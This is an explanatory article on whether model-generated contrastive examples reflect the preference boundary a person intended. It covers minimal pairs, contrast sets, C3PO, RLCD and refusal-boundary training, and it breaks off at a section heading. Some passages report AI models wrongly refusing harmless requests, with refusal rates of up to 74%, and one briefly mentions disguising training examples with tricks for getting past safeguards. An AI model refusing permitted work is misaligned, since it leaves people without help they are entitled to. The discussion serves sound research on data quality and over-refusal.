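# Whether Model-Generated Contrasting Examples Match the Boundary a Person Intended

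## What boundaries, contrast sets and minimal pairs are

A person can tell a language model what they want in one sentence, called a *stated preference*. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." To follow a stated preference, a model has to decide whether it applies to each request. Developers can train a model to do this with examples from both sides of the boundary between requests where the preference applies and requests where it doesn't. Few people will write hundreds of examples for each preference, so developers often have a language model write them. If that model misinterprets the preference, its examples can put the boundary somewhere the person didn't intend, and the model trained on them will learn the wrong boundary.

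Most requests are easy to sort. Some are not.

| Request | Does the preference apply? |
|---|---|
| An email asking the boss for Friday off | Yes |
| A reply to the boss's email about the budget | Yes |
| An email to a friend about the weekend | No |
| An email to a friend complaining about the boss | No |
| A chat message to the boss | Doubtful |
| One email to the boss and a friend together | Doubtful |
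| An email to the boss's assistant, who will forward it | Doubtful |

Read literally, the preference doesn't cover the chat message, because a chat message is not an email. But perhaps the person thinks emojis look unprofessional to a superior, in which case the preference should cover chat too. Or perhaps the boss's email program turns emojis into empty boxes, in which case emojis in chat are fine. The right answer depends on the person's reason, which the sentence doesn't give.

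The *intended boundary* is the division into "applies" and "does not apply" that the person would make if shown each case and given time to think. The person may never have thought about the joint email, so the boundary need not exist in their head as a finished rule, and the only sure way to find it is to ask them. The *generated boundary* is the division implied by the examples and labels that a model, the *generator*, produces from the stated preference. Suppose the generator writes ten chat messages to the boss and strips the emojis from all of them. The generated boundary now puts chat under "applies", whatever the person would have said. If the generator had written no chat messages, the treatment of chat would depend on how the trained model generalises.

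Examples made to show where a preference starts and stops are *contrastive examples*. The most useful negative ones resemble the cases that the preference covers, as the email complaining about the boss does, and are called *near-scope examples*. People also call such data "self-generated", which can mean that the model in training writes its own examples, or that a stronger model writes them all and the trained model learns from them. Stephan and colleagues mix the two by having GPT-4 write the requests and the model in training write and revise the answers. The arrangement matters because a model that learns from another model's examples can pick up new misreadings, while learning from its own examples can only reinforce the misreadings it already has.

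### Minimal pairs

The idea of showing a boundary with two nearly identical examples comes from linguistics. "Pat" and "bat" differ in one sound and mean different things, which is enough to show that English speakers treat *p* and *b* as separate sounds. Mid-twentieth-century linguists used such *minimal pairs* to work out the sound systems of languages they did not know. They also knew that two words can contrast for one group of speakers but not for another. "Bag" and "beg", for example, sound the same in some North American accents.

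Language model researchers adopted the method to test models on grammar. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs built from templates, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A model passes an item if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. The comparison is fair only when the two sentences match in length and vocabulary, since both affect probability regardless of grammar. A pair that differs in something besides the intended feature is a *confounded pair*, and nobody can tell which difference the model responded to.

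To check the labels, Warstadt and colleagues had 20 native speakers judge each of five pairs from every set. The majority agreed with the intended label on 96.4% of pairs, but individual speakers agreed only 88.6% of the time, even though the pairs tested textbook grammar. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, call the label the weak point of the method. The models they tried as substitutes for human judges missed most of the bad labels in the English data.

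Those results are from 2019 and used template sentences. Current models write minimal pairs well, at least in grammar. For *BLiMP-RO*, Popa, Feroiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 493 Romanian pairs by hand, on which native speakers agreed with the key 96% of the time. They then prompted Claude Opus 5.5 with a few examples to produce 6,000 more, and human annotators accepted 5,942 (99%). But Romanian grammar is one of the easiest cases, because millions of speakers share the rules and the model was trained on a vast amount of text that follows them. No comparable record exists of one person's preferences, such as how they feel about using emojis with their boss.

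The method carries over easily to preferences. "Draft an email to my boss saying I'll be late" and "Draft an email to my sister saying I'll be late" form a minimal pair for the emoji preference because they differ only in the recipient and should get different labels. Anyone can check that there is only one difference by reading the two requests, but it is harder to check that the labels should differ. "Draft an email to my boss" and "Draft a chat message to my boss" also differ in one respect, and whether they form a minimal pair depends on what the person would say about chat. A generator that gives these two requests opposite labels is guessing, and nothing in their text shows that the labels are a guess.

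Developers now train models on such pairs. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), both prompts in a pair name the same event or institution, but one asks the model to explain it and the other asks the model to argue for it. The pairs are meant to stop a model from refusing harmless questions merely because they mention an alarming subject. Adding them to the training data sharply reduced wrongful refusals near the boundary, and refusals of the harmful prompts stayed high.

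### Contrast sets and contrast consistency

A single pair shows that the boundary passes between two points, but not where it lies in other directions from the first point. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) therefore expands the pair into a set.

Gardner and colleagues started from a fault in ordinary test data. Researchers usually collect one large batch of examples and split it at random into training and test parts, so any oddity in the batch turns up in both. In one well-known dataset, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where it does. A model can learn that "cat" means "does not follow" and do well on the test while learning little about the task. More data from the same source would have the same oddity. Gardner and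 colleagues instead proposed picking individual test examples and examining the space close around each one.

The example in the middle is the *pivot*. Call it *x*. The local boundary around *x* is the set of all inputs near it together with their correct labels:

{(*x′*, *y′*) : *d*(*x*, *x′*) < *ε*}

Here *x′* is another input, *y′* its correct label, *d* some measure of distance and *ε* a cut-off. The local boundary is a set of labelled points because sentences do not lie in a continuous space where one could draw a line. A full list of the labels near *x* carries the same information as a line would. A *contrast set* is any sample from this boundary, usually chosen so that most of its members have a different label from the pivot. Gardner and colleagues gave no formula for *d* and left experts to judge what counts as a small but meaningful change.

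This makes a contrast set nearly the opposite of an adversarial example, an input altered to change the model's answer while the correct answer stays the same. The edits in a contrast set change the correct answer, to test whether the model's answer changes too.

The score that goes with the definition is *contrast consistency*, which gives a model credit for a set only if it is right on every item. Gardner and colleagues count the pivot too in their results. The difference from accuracy shows up when we test, on one set, a hypothetical model that has learned to drop emojis whenever the word "boss" appears.

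| Request | Correct behaviour | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Draft an email to my boss about the party (pivot) | No emojis | Right |
| Draft an email to my sister about the party | Emojis allowed | Right |
| Draft an email to my landlord about the party | Emojis allowed | Right |
| Draft a poem about the party | Emojis allowed | Right |
| Draft an email to my sister about my boss's party | Emojis allowed | Wrong |

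If the same thing happens with ten pivots, the model gets 40 of 50 items right, so its accuracy is 80% but its consistency is zero. A model that ignored the preference would get the same two scores by failing on the pivot each time. A third model might also make ten mistakes, but all in two of the ten sets. Its accuracy would be the same as that of the other two models, but its consistency would be 80%, because it has the boundary right around eight pivots and wrong around two.

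Consistency scores from sets of different sizes are not directly comparable, because larger sets are harder to get fully right. If a model is right 90% of the time and its errors fall at random, it will get 81% of pairs fully right but only 59% of sets of five.

A recent test shows the gap between accuracy and pair consistency in real classifiers. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (Yadav and Bhardwaj, 2026) presents 163 minimal pairs about abuse of women, written in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English in Roman script. Many pair a slur used against a woman with the same slur in a sentence that condemns it. Two simple classifiers had nearly equal accuracy, 0.825 and 0.847, but their pair consistency was 0.589 and 0.712. Yadav and Bhardwaj also report a perfect score for a frontier language model and treat it partly as a check on their labels. The score is weak evidence for the labels, because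 the model helped write the test and would be expected to agree with the test's boundary.

### What the 2020 study found

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten existing datasets. The people who wrote the edits were researchers who knew the datasets well, in most cases the ones who had created them. For most datasets an edit took one to three minutes, or roughly a person-week for 1,000 examples, though edits to grammatical analyses took a quarter of an hour each. They then tested models that were at or near the best of the time. Five of the ten results give the range (scores are percentages, and the measure differs by task):

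| Dataset and task | Original test | Contrast set | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ: yes/no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP: counting and arithmetic over a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| NLVR2: is a sentence true of two images? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| UD English: which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

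The largest drop was about 25 points, on DROP. The last row is perhaps the most informative. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the final phrase modifies "talks", but if it is changed to "with great urgency", it modifies "demanded". There are only two sensible answers, so a consistency of 17.3% means that the program nearly always gave the same one, whatever came after "with".

To check whether the edited examples were simply harder or badly written, Gardner and colleagues tested members of their own team who had not made the edits, using four of the datasets. Human accuracy on film reviews hardly changed, going from 94.3% to 93.9%. On a reading task called Quoref it fell by 6.8 points, compared with 15.1 for the model, so at least some of the model's drop there probably comes from harder items. The models are from an earlier era, and their scores don't show how current systems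 would perform. The method has lasted, along with several warnings that Gardner and colleagues gave about it.

They doubted that anyone could automate the work. A program can easily paraphrase an example, but moving one across the boundary in most cases "presupposes a model that can already perform the intended task", and few models could in 2020. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024), an early attempt with large language models, partly supported the doubt. Classifiers often scored higher on the contrast sets from GPT-4o than on the original test, a sign that the generated items were too easy and too far from the boundary. Models have improved greatly since, and the objection is now much weaker for tasks with a public standard, such as Romanian grammar. It remains stronger for preferences, because the intended task is to predict what one person would say about each case,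 and even a generator that excels at everything else has only the one sentence to work from.

Gardner and colleagues advised against having crowd workers make the edits that create contrast sets, because a dataset's creators know best what they meant it to test. Similarly, the person who stated a preference knows best what they meant by it.

They also kept models out of the editing. Someone who watches a model's answers while writing examples will drift towards that model's failures, and the set ends up reflecting the model's weaknesses instead of the task. They accepted trying a model on a few initial edits to see which phenomena deserved the effort, but no more than that. Generated data breaks this rule because a model writes every item. It can also have the opposite bias from the one they feared, since a generator may never produce the cases it would get wrong if it does not identify them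 as possible sources of error.

A failure on a contrast set proves that the model's boundary is wrong near the pivot, but even a perfect score on a good set does not prove that the boundary is right, because nobody can label every input in the neighbourhood. For example, if no set contains a chat message to the boss, a model can reach 100% consistency on the emoji preference and still treat chat in a way the person would reject.

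### Training on human edits, and when it fails

Contrast sets are for testing, but the same kind of edit can also serve as training data, called *counterfactually augmented data*. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to rewrite film reviews so that a negative review became positive or the reverse, stayed coherent, and changed no more than necessary. Each revision took about five minutes and paid $0.65. A simple word-counting classifier trained on 1,700 original reviews scored 80% on other originals but 51% on the rewritten ones, which is chance level. When trained on originals and rewrites together, it scored 83.7% on originals and 87.3% on rewrites. The first classifier did poorly on rewrites because it had learned that "romantic" signals a good review and "horror" a bad one. Workers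 left such words in place when they flipped a review, so in the combined data "horror" appeared equally often under both labels and no longer predicted either.

Kaushik and colleagues gave each review to two workers to edit, and only about a quarter of the places that either worker changed were changed by both. There are usually many ways to edit a text so that its label changes, and each edit shows only one of them.

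*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) shows that the edits that teach a classifier to ignore false clues also teach it to ignore any true clue that nobody edited. Suppose a picture shows two children eating, and the sentence is "The two children are eating something". A worker can make the sentence false by changing "eating" to "drinking", or by changing "two" to "three". If every worker changes the verb, the number words stay the same in every edit. They then appear equally under both labels, as "horror" did, and the classifier learns to ignore them.

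Joshi and He made this precise in a simplified linear model. Some features truly determine the label, others only happen to go along with it, and both groups start out equally strong. If the edits touch every true feature, training recovers the ideal classifier. If they touch only some, the result depends on the edited features' share of the true signal, measured by the squared length of their mean vector, with the total set to 1. When that share is below (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.77, the classifier ends up with a larger error than it would have had with no edits. The exact threshold depends on the model's assumptions and should not be applied to real text. Joshi and He then confirmed on real data that partial editing can do worse than no editing. A model trained on edits that only inserted words scored 55% on edits involving negation, while a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data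 scored 69%.

Their other results support the same conclusion. When the total amount of data was fixed, using more kinds of edit gave better results on a new dataset. Adding more edits helped only up to about 2,000 examples, after which ordinary data did better. With RoBERTa, a stronger model than BERT, the edits no longer helped (70.0% against 73.8%). Workers also often made a true sentence false by adding "not", so models trained on the edits relied even more on the false clue of negation words.

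The emoji preference has the same weakness. Suppose a generator makes all its negative examples by changing the recipient, from the boss to a sister or a landlord, and never changes the medium. Every example is then an email, so the trained model can't learn from them that the preference applies only to email. It may well drop emojis from chat messages to the boss and from the toast at the boss's birthday, even though every label in the data was correct. A *coverage gap* is a kind of case that the person cares about but that no example covers.

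Human workers wrote the edits in both of these studies, and the classifiers are long out of date. Results with model-written edits are still mixed in 2026. *Macro* (2026) compared several ways of generating such edits for text classification. One method improved accuracy on both datasets tested, while a weaker one lowered it by 0.8% on one dataset and 2.2% on the other.

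## How models turn a stated preference into contrasting examples

Stephan and colleagues describe step by step how to turn a one-sentence preference into a full set of training examples. Their method, Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization (C3PO), trains a model on examples from both sides of the boundary. They developed it because a model given a preference in its instructions applied it far too widely, even when told to apply it only where relevant. The method dates from early 2024 and the models they used are long out of date, but current pipelines share much of its design.

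### How C3PO writes its examples

GPT-4 begins by listing categories of request, each slightly broader than the topic of the preference, so that every category has room for requests on both sides of the boundary. For each category it then writes *in-scope* requests, to which the preference applies, and near-scope requests, to which it doesn't. A third group, the *out-of-scope* requests, has nothing to do with the preference and comes from an existing dataset. One of the preferences in the study is that the model should answer specific Python questions with a code snippet and no explanation:

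| Group | Who wrote it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In-scope | GPT-4 | Write a basic Queue class in Python. |
| Near-scope | GPT-4 | Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP? |
| Out-of-scope | Existing dataset | When did the Haitian revolution begin? |

Each preference gets 32 categories, 960 near-scope requests and 960 out-of-scope requests. The model in training answers all the requests. It then revises its in-scope answers to follow the preference, so each in-scope request has an original answer and a revised one. The instructions for revising don't let the model decide that the preference doesn't apply, so the boundary depends entirely on which list GPT-4 put a request on.

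GPT-4 draws this boundary without being told what change the person wants. Its instructions for writing requests include the topic of the preference, which in the emoji example would be a phrase such as "drafting emails to my boss", with no mention of emojis. GPT-4 therefore could not consider whether someone who dislikes emojis in emails to a superior might dislike them in chat too.

The instructions also rule out doubtful cases. In-scope requests must be "so clearly within the topic" that a person would always want the change, and near-scope requests "so clearly outside the topic" that the person never would. GPT-4 also gets a sample correction to imitate, in which the topic to avoid is the quality of Airbus aircraft. The sample changes a draft request comparing Embraer's safety record with Airbus's into a request about Embraer alone. Keeping to clear cases should reduce *label errors*,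 which are examples whose label the person would reject. But then a doubtful case, such as an email to both the boss and a friend, should appear on neither list.

### What the training rewards

Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which in C3PO has three terms:

*L* = *L*_DPO(in-scope) + *λ*₁ *L*_SFT(out-of-scope) + *λ*₂ *L*_SFT(near-scope)

The first term makes the model follow the preference. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way to train on pairs of answers. For a request *x* with revised answer *y*⁺ and original answer *y*⁻, the DPO loss is

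−log *σ*( *β* log [*π*(*y*⁺|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*⁺|*x*)] − *β* log [*π*(*y*⁻|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*⁻|*x*)] )

Here *π* gives the probabilities of the model in training, *π*₀ gives those of the model before training, and *σ* maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the revised answer becomes more likely, and the original answer less likely, than before training. The constant *β* controls how far *π* may move from *π*₀, and Stephan and colleagues set it to 0.1.

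The other two terms use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which makes a given answer more likely. The answers used here are the model's own original ones, so these terms preserve its behaviour where the preference doesn't apply. The weights *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set the strength of these terms, and both had to be above zero for the method to work well. But raising the near-scope weight above 0.1 sharply reduced how well the model followed the preference and barely reduced how much the preference spread to other requests.

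Stephan and colleagues also worked out what the first term would produce if training ran to its optimum. Write *π*⁻ for the model answering normally and *π*⁺ for the same model revising its answer to follow the preference. The optimum is then proportional to

(*π*⁺ / (*π*⁻)^(1−*β*))^(1/*β*)

With *β* at 0.1, this is the tenth power of *π*⁺ divided by the ninth power of *π*⁻, so training exaggerates whatever the revisions changed. Suppose the original model closes half its emails to the boss formally and half warmly, and the revisions drop emojis but also close 60% of the emails formally. If the answers differ in no other way, the optimal model closes about 98% of them formally, although the person never mentioned closings. Stephan and colleagues trained for one pass through the data, which may not get that far but pushes in the same direction.

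The generated pairs represent the change that the person wants only "to the extent that the model *π*₀ can correctly interpret the given feedback". Here, *π*₀ is the model that revises the answers. GPT-4 must also interpret the preference correctly, because it decides where the preference applies.

### What the C3PO test measured

The test used 100 preferences, half written by Stephan and colleagues and half by GPT-4. The model trained was Mistral-7B, a small open model. For each test request, the score was 1 if the new answer followed the preference and the old one didn't, 0 if there was no difference, and −1 if the change went the wrong way. Simple rules were enough to score 14 preferences, such as those about particular words, and GPT-4 scored the other 86 on a graded scale.

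In-scope adherence is the average score on in-scope requests. Out-of-scope change is the average absolute value of the score on near-scope and out-of-scope requests, where nothing should change. The overall score is the average of in-scope adherence and one minus out-of-scope change.

| Method | In-scope adherence | Out-of-scope change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference in the instructions | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
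| The same, with reasoning about relevance first | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.578 |
| Fine-tuning on revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.6005 |
| The same, plus near-scope and out-of-scope examples | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.617 |
| DPO on in-scope pairs only | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.4045 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.7065 |

A model that ignored every preference would score 0 for following the preference, 0 for unwanted change, and 0.5 overall. Putting the preference in the instructions was therefore only a little better than doing nothing, and DPO on in-scope pairs alone was worse. Compared with the model given instructions, C3PO followed the preference about a sixth less but made 70% less unwanted change. The comparison with DPO alone is the best evidence that examples from outside the boundary help, because C3PO differs from it only in adding them.

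These scores measure how well the model learned GPT-4's boundary. Stephan and colleagues trained and tuned the model on 80% of the requests in each category and tested it on the rest, so GPT-4 wrote the in-scope and near-scope test requests under the same instructions as the training requests. If GPT-4 interpreted a preference too broadly, the training and test requests would share the mistake, and a model that learned it perfectly would get full marks. The scoring would not reveal the mistake either, because GPT-4 judged only which of two answers followed the preference better, not whether the preference should apply to the request.

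Stephan and colleagues do not report, in the paper or its appendices, that a person checked whether the requests were on the right side of each preference's boundary. They could have checked the requests for the 50 preferences they wrote themselves. For example, whoever wrote "When recommending recipes for family dinners, only give me vegetarian recipes" could have said whether it covers a birthday lunch. Nobody could have done this for the other 50, because GPT-4 invented them and no person had a boundary in mind.

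### Contrasting answers instead of requests

C3PO contrasts situations, such as an email to the boss and an email to a friend. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023), an earlier method, keeps the situation fixed and contrasts two answers to it. It was designed to train models to follow general principles, such as harmlessness, without human labels. The usual approach at the time was to have a model write two answers to the same prompt, then have a *judge model*, which labels examples in place of a person, pick the better one. But the two answers were often so alike that the choice was close to arbitrary. In one example, a user wants to spread an insult about someone. Both answers helped the user do it, yet the judge model gave one of them a 58% chance of being better.

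RLCD avoids the judge by using two versions of the prompt, one describing the assistant's reply as harmless and the other as harmful. The model answers both, and the answer to the "harmless" version automatically gets the label "preferred". A second model learns to predict these labels, and its predictions are the reward for training the original model. For the user with the insult, one RLCD answer warned against the idea and the other encouraged it, so the label was plainly right.

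Yang and colleagues give two criteria for writing the prompts. The "good" prompt should be more likely than the "bad" one to produce the desired quality, and the two should otherwise be worded as similarly as possible. If one prompt were longer or more polite, its answers might be too, and the model would learn to prefer length or politeness. They found that matching the wording was often more worthwhile than pushing strongly for the desired quality. Linguists avoid confounded pairs for the same reason, but here the matching applies to the prompts, and well-matched prompts can still produce answers that differ in unintended ways.

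Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLCD gives up examples close to the boundary to get more accurate labels. This tradeoff worked well with a weak model. When people compared the results on a scale where 4.5 each is a tie, RLCD beat the judge method on harmlessness by 5.62 to 3.38 with a 7-billion-parameter model generating the data. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 4.71 to 4.29, and on a separate set of helpfulness prompts the two methods nearly tied (4.51 to 4.49). The larger model was probably a better judge, so avoiding the judge helped less, and today's models are far more capable than either of these.

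RLCD also has no way to mark where a preference stops applying, because it was designed for principles that always apply. Given the emoji preference, it could take a request for an email to the boss, generate one answer without emojis and one with them, and label the first "preferred". The model would learn that emojis are bad, but not that they are fine in an email to a friend. DPO on in-scope pairs has the same limitation, and in the C3PO test it changed the model's behaviour more outside the boundary (0.517) than inside it (0.326).

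### When a single negative example gives the wrong signal

In 2026, researchers still commonly contrast a model's outputs under two different contexts, though mostly for tasks where a program can check the answer. *RLCSD* (Pan, Tao and colleagues, 2026) applies self-distillation to mathematics and logic puzzles. The same model acts as teacher and student, but the teacher also sees a correct solution as a hint. The student learns from how much the hint changes the probability of each token, or word fragment, in its answer.

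Pan and colleagues found that the hint mostly changed the style of the answer. On mathematics problems, it shifted words such as "Wait" and "Therefore" about three times as much as numbers and symbols. To remove the effect, they gave the teacher a wrong solution in an identical template, which even labelled the wrong answer as correct, and subtracted:

signal = log *π*(token | correct hint) − log *π*(token | wrong hint)

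If simply having a hint changes the style, that change should appear in both terms and mostly cancel out. The remainder should be positive where the student's answer is right and negative where it is wrong.

This worked for right answers, where the average signal was positive 98.9% of the time. It could fail badly for wrong answers, because the student may make one mistake while the wrong hint contains another. The student's answer then conflicts with both hints, and the difference can have either sign. Pan and colleagues tested the worst case by having a judge model choose the wrong hint least similar to the student's answer, and 51% of the signals then had the wrong sign. The rate fell below 8% when they averaged over several randomly drawn wrong hints, though part of that improvement presumably came from no longer choosing the least similar hint rather than from averaging. In a separate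 test, replacing the average with a single random hint lowered scores by 1.6 points in mathematics and 3.8 in logic.

A program checks the final answer and sets the direction of each update, while the averaged contrast signal only adjusts the update's size for individual tokens. When the contrast set the direction instead, scores fell by 2.7 points in mathematics and 5.8 in logic, a larger drop than any other tested change caused.

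Negative examples of a preference are just as varied, but no such program is available for them. *RLCSD* didn't test preferences, so its error rates don't carry over. Still, like Joshi and He's results, it is a reason to use several kinds of negative example.

### Boundary pairs for refusals

*Safety for Whom?* is probably the current work most similar to C3PO. It aims to make models refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. Its results show why training also needs examples of requests the model should answer. In one run, training only on refusals raised refusals of the targeted requests from 9% to 85%, but it also raised wrongful refusals from 2% to 74% on a standard set of 250 harmless prompts with alarming wording.

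A generator makes the study's pairs of harmful and harmless requests by rewriting existing harmful ones. Unlike GPT-4 in C3PO, it has to produce borderline cases as well as clear ones. The training resembles C3PO's, with one term that teaches refusals and another that keeps the model close to its original behaviour on harmless requests. Adding the harmless halves of the pairs to the training reduced wrongful refusals on new pairs from 32.9% to 4.2%. But refusals of the harmful halves also fell, from 91.9% to 87.7%, so the model let more harmful requests through.

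The new pairs came from a separate collection of requests, so this test is somewhat harder than C3PO's. But the same kind of generator produced them, so the result again mostly shows agreement with a generated boundary. *Safety for Whom?* calls the boundary "a normative deployment choice, not objective ground truth".

The same study found that filtering can remove cases from the data before training starts. The model is instructed to refuse each request, and a safety model discards any answer that doesn't count as a refusal. With one attempt per request, this removed 8,009 requests, or 19.9% of the total. These are plausibly the most informative requests, because the model tended to answer them even when told not to. Repeating the attempt with increasingly strong instructions reduced the loss to 79 requests. Discarding failed attempts without flagging them can therefore leave an unintended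 gap in the data's coverage.

### Generating examples from written rules

Many pipelines now start from more than a one-sentence description. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) includes a simple example, a prompt for writing conversations in which an assistant does or doesn't follow the user's instruction, to be used as training data for a classifier. The generator gets a paragraph defining the class, one hand-written example of it, and 25 openings it has already used and shouldn't repeat. It must write new examples that vary widely. A more detailed version describes the kinds of conversation the classifier will face and has the generator write each batch about a single kind. This covers the listed kinds more evenly, but the list still has to include the cases that matter.

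Companies use longer documents, often called constitutions, that set out what a model should and shouldn't do. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how to use such a document to train a filter for harmful requests and answers. A model trained to be helpful without refusing writes requests across the document's categories, then writes both a harmful and a harmless answer to each. Another model removes accidental refusals. Further steps translate and paraphrase the examples, or disguise them with known tricks for getting past safeguards, and are meant to keep the meaning unchanged. These steps vary the wording but can't correct the boundary, because each variant keeps the label of its original example.

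*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, applies the idea of contrast sets to this kind of filter. Its constitution divides 46 policies into 2,940 subcategories. For every harmful subcategory, the pipeline generates harmless counterparts that keep the subject and the alarming vocabulary but change the intent or framing, for instance to journalism or medical care. The pipeline therefore covers harmless cases systematically, whereas C3PO relies on whatever categories GPT-4 generates.

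The harmless counterparts in *HaloGuard 1.0* are meant to be requests that a real user might send, so they are more realistic than minimal edits would be, but they can differ from the harmful requests in several ways at once. If the harmless requests mention a profession more often, for example, the filter may learn to treat "I'm a journalist" as a sign that a request is safe. Astroware checks for some differences that could mislead the filter in this way, such as length.

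Unlike the C3PO test, Astroware's test used seven outside benchmarks with their own labels. The smaller of its two filters wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. After reviewing the failures, Astroware attributed most of the apparent misses to mistakes in the benchmarks' labels. Some probably are mistakes, but others may occur because the constitution's boundary differs from the benchmark's, in which case neither label is simply wrong.

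Other pipelines use written rules without generating explicit negative examples. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, adapted a method that Anthropic had published earlier in the year. Claude Opus 5 does nearly all the work:

1. It extracts principles from individual sections of Claude's constitution.
2. It invents scenarios that put each principle under pressure.
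3. It drafts conversations in which a user seeks difficult advice, and stories about an AI that behaves well. It rewrites the user's side to be more realistic, then answers again with the relevant section of the constitution in view.
4. It scores each document for quality and for consistency with the constitution, and a filter removes the unsuitable ones.

This produced about 18,000 documents, none of which shows a case where a principle doesn't apply. The contrast comes from a second set, which the same pipeline generated from a handbook on careful work that contains no values. Lowet and Kurzeja trained a small add-on to a model on each set and subtracted one from the other, so that effects common to both, such as format and tone, would largely cancel. Pan and colleagues used a wrong hint for much the same purpose.

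The subtraction can separate the constitution's content from the style of generated text, but it doesn't show where a principle stops applying. The resulting add-ons made models better at resisting attempts to misuse them, but also raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points. That increase can't be attributed to the missing negative examples alone, because a different technique, which directly strengthens a model's tendency to refuse, caused a similar increase.

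### Choosing the label before writing the text

In most of these pipelines, a model interprets the rule while it writes the example. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) separates the two steps for sorting Portuguese legal communications, where real examples are scarce. A program creates a specification, with fields such as the type of act, the deadline and the court, and code computes the correct labels from it. The pipeline then turns the specification into text. The labels always match the specification, but the text may still express it badly. To catch this, a classifier has to recognise the type of act in each new text template, and the developers rewrite any template that reads as a different act.

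They also test for shortcuts. A classifier that sees only surface features, such as the length of the text or whether it contains a particular phrase, must do no better than chance at predicting the label. They plant some shortcuts to check that the test can detect them. If a feature legitimately helps determine one label, they allow it for that label only.

The emoji preference would fit this design. The specification could have fields for the recipient and the medium, and the code would return "applies" when the recipient is the boss and the medium is email. Whoever writes the code would have to decide what it returns when the medium is chat. The person who stated the preference could then read one line and correct it, instead of noticing a pattern across ten generated chat messages. But this only works for distinctions that somebody thought to include as fields. It is also harder for a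 preference such as "use a more casual tone in work emails to people on my team", where it may be unclear which emails count as work.

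## Why a generated boundary can differ from the intended one

A model can learn a generated boundary almost perfectly and still mishandle many of the requests its user cares about. To see why, let *h* be the label the person would give a request, *g* the label the generator would give it, and *f* the trained model's label. Each label is either "applies" or "does not apply".

### What a score on generated labels measures

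*D*(*f*, *g*) is the share of requests on which *f* and *g* disagree, and likewise for the other pairs. The person wants *D*(*f*, *h*) to be small. When the generator supplies the test labels, as GPT-4 did for C3PO, the test measures *D*(*f*, *g*) instead.

Anyone who also knows how often the generator and the person disagree can put limits on the missing figure. There are only two labels, so if *f* differs from *g* and *g* differs from *h* on the same request, *f* and *h* agree there. Therefore

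*D*(*f*, *h*) = *D*(*f*, *g*) + *D*(*g*, *h*) − 2*B*

where *B* is the share of requests on which both disagreements occur. Suppose *f* and *g* disagree on 5% of requests, and *g* and *h* on 20%. *B* must lie between 0 and 5%, so the trained model and the person disagree on between 15% and 25% of requests. If the two disagreements are independent, *B* is 1% and the answer is 23%. The test reports 95% accuracy in every case. Better training doesn't solve the problem, because a model that copied the generator exactly would score 100% and still disagree with the person on 20% of requests.

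The low end of the range requires the model to differ from the generator mainly where the generator is wrong. That can happen if the generator's mistakes are scattered, because they have no pattern for the model to learn. But a mistake that follows a rule, such as counting chat as email, is as easy to learn as a correct label. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) compares the effects of the two kinds of mistake on a small classifier trained on 2,818 messages, such as support tickets, that a language model had written and labelled. Replacing about 20% of the training labels with random wrong answers lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. Replacing the same number with the answer most easily confused with the right one lowered it by 7.4 points. Each figure comes from a single training run, and Khan and Misri used the test items to decide which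 answers were most confusable, so the gap may be overstated.

Learned mistakes can be very common in practice. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) examines a 2015 dataset of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories whose definitions the dataset's creators never published. Seven annotators spent about two years checking every page and found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong, yet the best model has a reported accuracy of 98.8%. If the test pages have the same error rate as the rest, that model must have reproduced at least 88% of their wrong labels. It could do so because the mistakes followed the same pattern in the training and test data. For example, of the 3,878 pages wrongly labeled "letter" that received a corrected label, 84% were memos. Duplicates probably helped too, since about 35% of the test pages have a near-copy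 in the training data.

Checking the labels with a model only partly helps. Khan and Misri had the generator label each message a second time without seeing the intended answer, and they dropped every mismatch. This can't remove a mistake that the generator makes both times, and they acknowledge that "accuracy here is agreement with that labeller". A model from a different family agreed with 96.5% of the test labels, which suggests that random errors are rare but doesn't show how a person would label the messages.

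*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) makes this limitation precise for models that judge pairs of contradictory statements. If two models each accept both statements, both have made a mistake, which can be detected without knowing which statement is true. But if both accept the same statement and reject the other, their verdicts look the same whether they chose the true statement or the false one. Similarly, two models may agree that the emoji preference covers chat, whether or not the person thinks it does.

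Generated tests can also favour some models over others. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) found that search systems based on language models often scored too well on generated tests, especially when a model had also supplied the labels.

### Four faults in the examples

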